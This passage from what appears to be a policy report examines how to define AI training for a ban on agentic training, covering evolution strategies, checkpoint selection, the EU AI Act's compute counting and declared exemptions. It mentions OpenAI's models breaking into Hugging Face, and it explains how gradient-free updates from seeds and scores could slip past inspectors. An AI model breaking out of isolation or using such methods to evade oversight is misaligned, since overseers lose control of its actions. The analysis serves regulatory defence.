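With s = 0.023 and 10 to 30 candidates, the limit is 0.05 to 0.06, about the size of many real improvements. Any remaining gain comes from real differences between the checkpoints, which Wallace and colleagues relied on when they used Cybench to decide when to stop.

Selection can do much more when there are thousands of candidates. In *Neural Thickets* (2026), Gan and Isola made 5,000 copies of a language model, added random noise to each copy's weights, scored them all, kept the best and combined their answers by voting. They did this once, without computing gradients. A reply, *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026), reports that this raised one model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 63.3% to 74.7%. The reply's own method left the weights unchanged and randomly raised or lowered the probability of each output token. It also kept the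 best versions and combined their answers by voting, and it reached 81.3%. Both results come from mathematics problems rather than agentic tasks. But a rule that counts only weight changes as training would include the first method and exclude the second, although the two are nearly identical and the second scored higher.

### Changing weights without gradients

Evolution strategies turn this kind of trial and error into a repeatable training method. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied them to every weight of models with up to eight billion weights. Each round goes as follows:

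1. Make N slightly different copies of the model by adding random noise to its weights. The noise for copy n is εₙ, a list with one random number per weight.
2. Have each copy attempt the tasks and record its reward, Rₙ.
3. Convert the rewards to a common scale, Zₙ = (Rₙ − R̄) / s, where R̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the N rewards.
4. Update the original weights: θ ← θ + α · (1/N) · Σₙ Zₙ εₙ, where α sets the size of the step.

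The weights move towards the noise in copies that did well and away from the noise in copies that did badly. Here εₙ replaces the gradient in the formula for the bug-fixing example near the start of this report. There is no backward pass, so the chips need little more memory than they need to run the model.

Qiu and colleagues used only 30 copies per round and tested the method on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Qwen-2.5-3B solved 10.0% of the puzzles before training, 32.5% after the best of the standard reinforcement learning methods, and 60.5% after evolution strategies. Evolution strategies also outperformed the standard methods on the other six models they tried.

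Evolution strategies also work on agents, not only on single-answer tasks like Countdown. In *Agentic ESOpt*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that the method suits long tasks because it assigns credit to a whole change of weights rather than to individual actions. On Sudoku puzzles that took at least 15 moves, it beat the best reinforcement learning method by 12.5 percentage points, though this was a difference of only four puzzles out of 32. On shorter puzzles the methods were about equal. On WebArena-Lite, a set of tasks on websites, it raised Qwen3.5-27B's success rate from 29.5% to 36.2%, while a method that only improved the model's instructions reached 33.9%. Zheng and colleagues also say that evolution strategies have done slightly worse than reinforcement learning on single-answer tasks, which is less favorable than Qiu and colleagues' results. *Beyond the Capability Boundary*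 (2026) describes another gradient-free method, for agents that search the web and run code, which needs only questions and their correct answers.

These methods would get past several of the checks in earlier sections. The chips run almost only inference. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) describes a version in which every output in a batch comes from a differently altered model, with no loss of speed. Machines also don't need to send each other new weights. Qiu and colleagues store only the random seed for each copy's noise, so in principle a machine with the old weights could rebuild the new ones from 30 seeds and 30 scores, which take up less than a kilobyte. The update uses only the scores, so there is no batch of transcripts for an inspector to read.

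A rule that forbids computing weight updates "from agentic transcripts" would therefore miss evolution strategies unless it also covered updates computed from the scores. Custodians who return a score for every checkpoint would supply all the data the method needs, though a limit on submissions would stop this. The run that Gan and Isola used for comparison needed 30 copies in each of 167 rounds, or about 5,000 scored versions.

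### Mechanism, purpose or effect

A regime could define training by mechanism, as any change to a model's weights. An inspector can check for such changes without knowing anyone's intentions, and the definition covers evolution strategies as well as gradient-based methods. But a LoRA adapter leaves the original weights untouched, and so does a list of adjustments to token probabilities, so the definition should cover any learned numbers used to compute the model's output. Even then, it leaves out harness search, and a ban based on it would forbid worst-case tests like OpenAI's.

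A definition by purpose would count any work meant to improve capability as training. It would include harness search and could exclude a test copy, but the inspector would have to establish what the developer intended. The same 384 travel-planning episodes could serve as a test or as preparation for fine-tuning, and a developer may decide which only after seeing the results.

If training were defined by its effect, work would count as training when it made the model more capable. This definition is closest to what worries the public, and it would require testing the model before and after the work. Taken literally, though, it would mean that OpenAI was not training gpt-oss when it ran reinforcement learning on 264 hacking challenges, because the scores did not clearly rise. It could also penalise a company whose translation tool accidentally became a better agent. Developers could keep each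 improvement too small to measure, unless the regulator compared every version with the original instead of the previous one.

#### How the EU counts training computation

The EU's AI Act comes closest to officially defining training by its purpose. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Recital 111 counts toward that total the computation used for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", including pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning.

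The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not legally binding, explain how to apply this. Developers should count all computing that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities, particularly anything that contributes directly to changing the weights. If they train on synthetic data that is not public, they must also count the computing used to generate it, including any data they discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts all 100. Tian and colleagues would therefore count all 384 episodes, although they kept only 82. By the same reasoning, generating reinforcement learning episodes would probably count as part of training for the EU's purposes.

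The Commission excludes "purely diagnostic processes" that do not enhance capabilities, and gives model evaluations and red-teaming as examples. It also excludes the training of auxiliary models, such as reward models, and computing that helps only through lessons people learn. For models without systemic risk, it counts only computing that contributes directly to weight updates.

Three of the cases are awkward under these rules:

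- *Reused tests.* An evaluation is exempt when the developer runs it, but if the developer later trains on the transcripts, the computing has contributed to the model's capabilities and should count. The developer would have to revise its total months afterwards.
- *Worst-case fine-tuning.* OpenAI's work on gpt-oss was red-teaming, which points towards exemption, but it also changed weights. The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after pre-training as part of the same model's life, so it is unclear whether a separate test copy escapes the count.
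- *Harness search.* The weights do not change, so arguably the model's own capabilities do not either. Yet the exclusion for human lessons does not quite fit, because in Tian and colleagues' experiment a program learned the lessons.

These ambiguities are tolerable in the guidelines because the guidelines are used to apply a compute threshold. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure, which at 10²⁵ operations allows an error of 3 × 10²⁴. Prime Intellect's two-day reinforcement learning run, which trained a coding agent, used close to 10²² operations, or about 1/300 of that error. A ban on agentic training would have to classify individual runs of this size correctly.

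The Commission does not count the generation of publicly accessible synthetic data, because such data may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. This may be a loophole, since a developer could publish its agentic transcripts and then train on them without counting the episodes, though it would still have to count the weight updates.

#### The definitions applied

| Case | Mechanism: weights change | Purpose: meant to improve capability | Effect: capability rises |
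|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned copy for a worst-case test | Training | Not training if the aim is measurement, though the developer does try to improve the copy | Training in biology; unclear in cybersecurity |
| Attacker trained for red-teaming | Training, of the attacker | Disputable | Training if its attacks succeed more often |
| Fine-tuning on saved transcripts | Training | Training | Training for Tian and colleagues; not for Wallace and colleagues |
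| Harness, prompt or memory search | Not training | Training, if the rule covers the whole system | Usually training of the system; the model alone is unchanged |
| Choosing among a few checkpoints | Not training | Training | Small gains, partly luck |
| Evolution strategies | Training | Training | Training |

A ban on agentic training probably has to define training by whether the weights change, because inspectors can check weights but not intentions. The ban could exempt weight changes made only for measurement. Harness search, which leaves the weights unchanged, would instead require retesting the finished system.

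### Exemptions by declaration

The strongest candidate for an exemption is a fine-tuned copy that the developer destroys after the test. The regulator would lose useful information without such tests, and the product on sale would be no more capable because of them. But a developer's promise to delete the copy is worth little by itself, because nobody can prove that no other copy exists. An inspector would have to control the copy from the beginning:

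1. Before the test, the developer declares the starting checkpoint, the training data, the number of weight updates and the end date.
2. The developer fine-tunes the copy, and evaluators test it, on an isolated cluster with the same rules as the one for in-house tests. It should be a separate cluster, so that a weight update on the ordinary one still proves a violation.
3. A custodian wipes the weights, adapters and transcripts.
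4. The inspector checks, by re-execution, that the released model descends from the declared training run and not from the test copy.

Deleting the transcripts is as important as deleting the weights, because about eighty transcripts could be enough to pass on part of the copy's skill to the released model. The developer would still keep its environments and whatever its staff had learned about which training methods worked. The Commission accepts that kind of leak in its own count, and a tool-only regime could reduce it by having approved outsiders do the fine-tuning.

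The copy would be a forbidden agent for as long as it existed, so it would need better isolation than OpenAI had when its models broke into Hugging Face.

An attacker trained for red-teaming could qualify on the same terms. The inspector would also have to check that nobody used its attacks to train the target tool, because training a tool to resist them across many steps is agentic training.

Harness search could be exempt from the ban if the developer declares it, keeps the weights fixed, and keeps the transcripts out of training. An inspector could check that the weights stayed fixed with output fingerprints. The transcripts matter because a better harness can produce better training data. In *Mage-VL-Cowork*, Microsoft's team first improved the harness of the model that produced the transcripts. A student trained on transcripts from the better of two harnesses scored 12.5 points higher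 than one trained on transcripts from the other. A regulator would still need to retest a tool when its harness changed substantially. Since the harness in *Pistis Technical Report* also helped a model it was not built for, regulators should probably test with the strongest harness they can find, whoever made it.

A developer choosing among checkpoints would only have to declare every candidate and its score, and the inspector would check that each candidate came from a permitted run. That check also helps against evolution strategies, which a developer could present as a long series of checkpoint tests. The developer would struggle to explain five thousand slightly different versions of a model as an evaluation if none of them could be traced to a declared training run.
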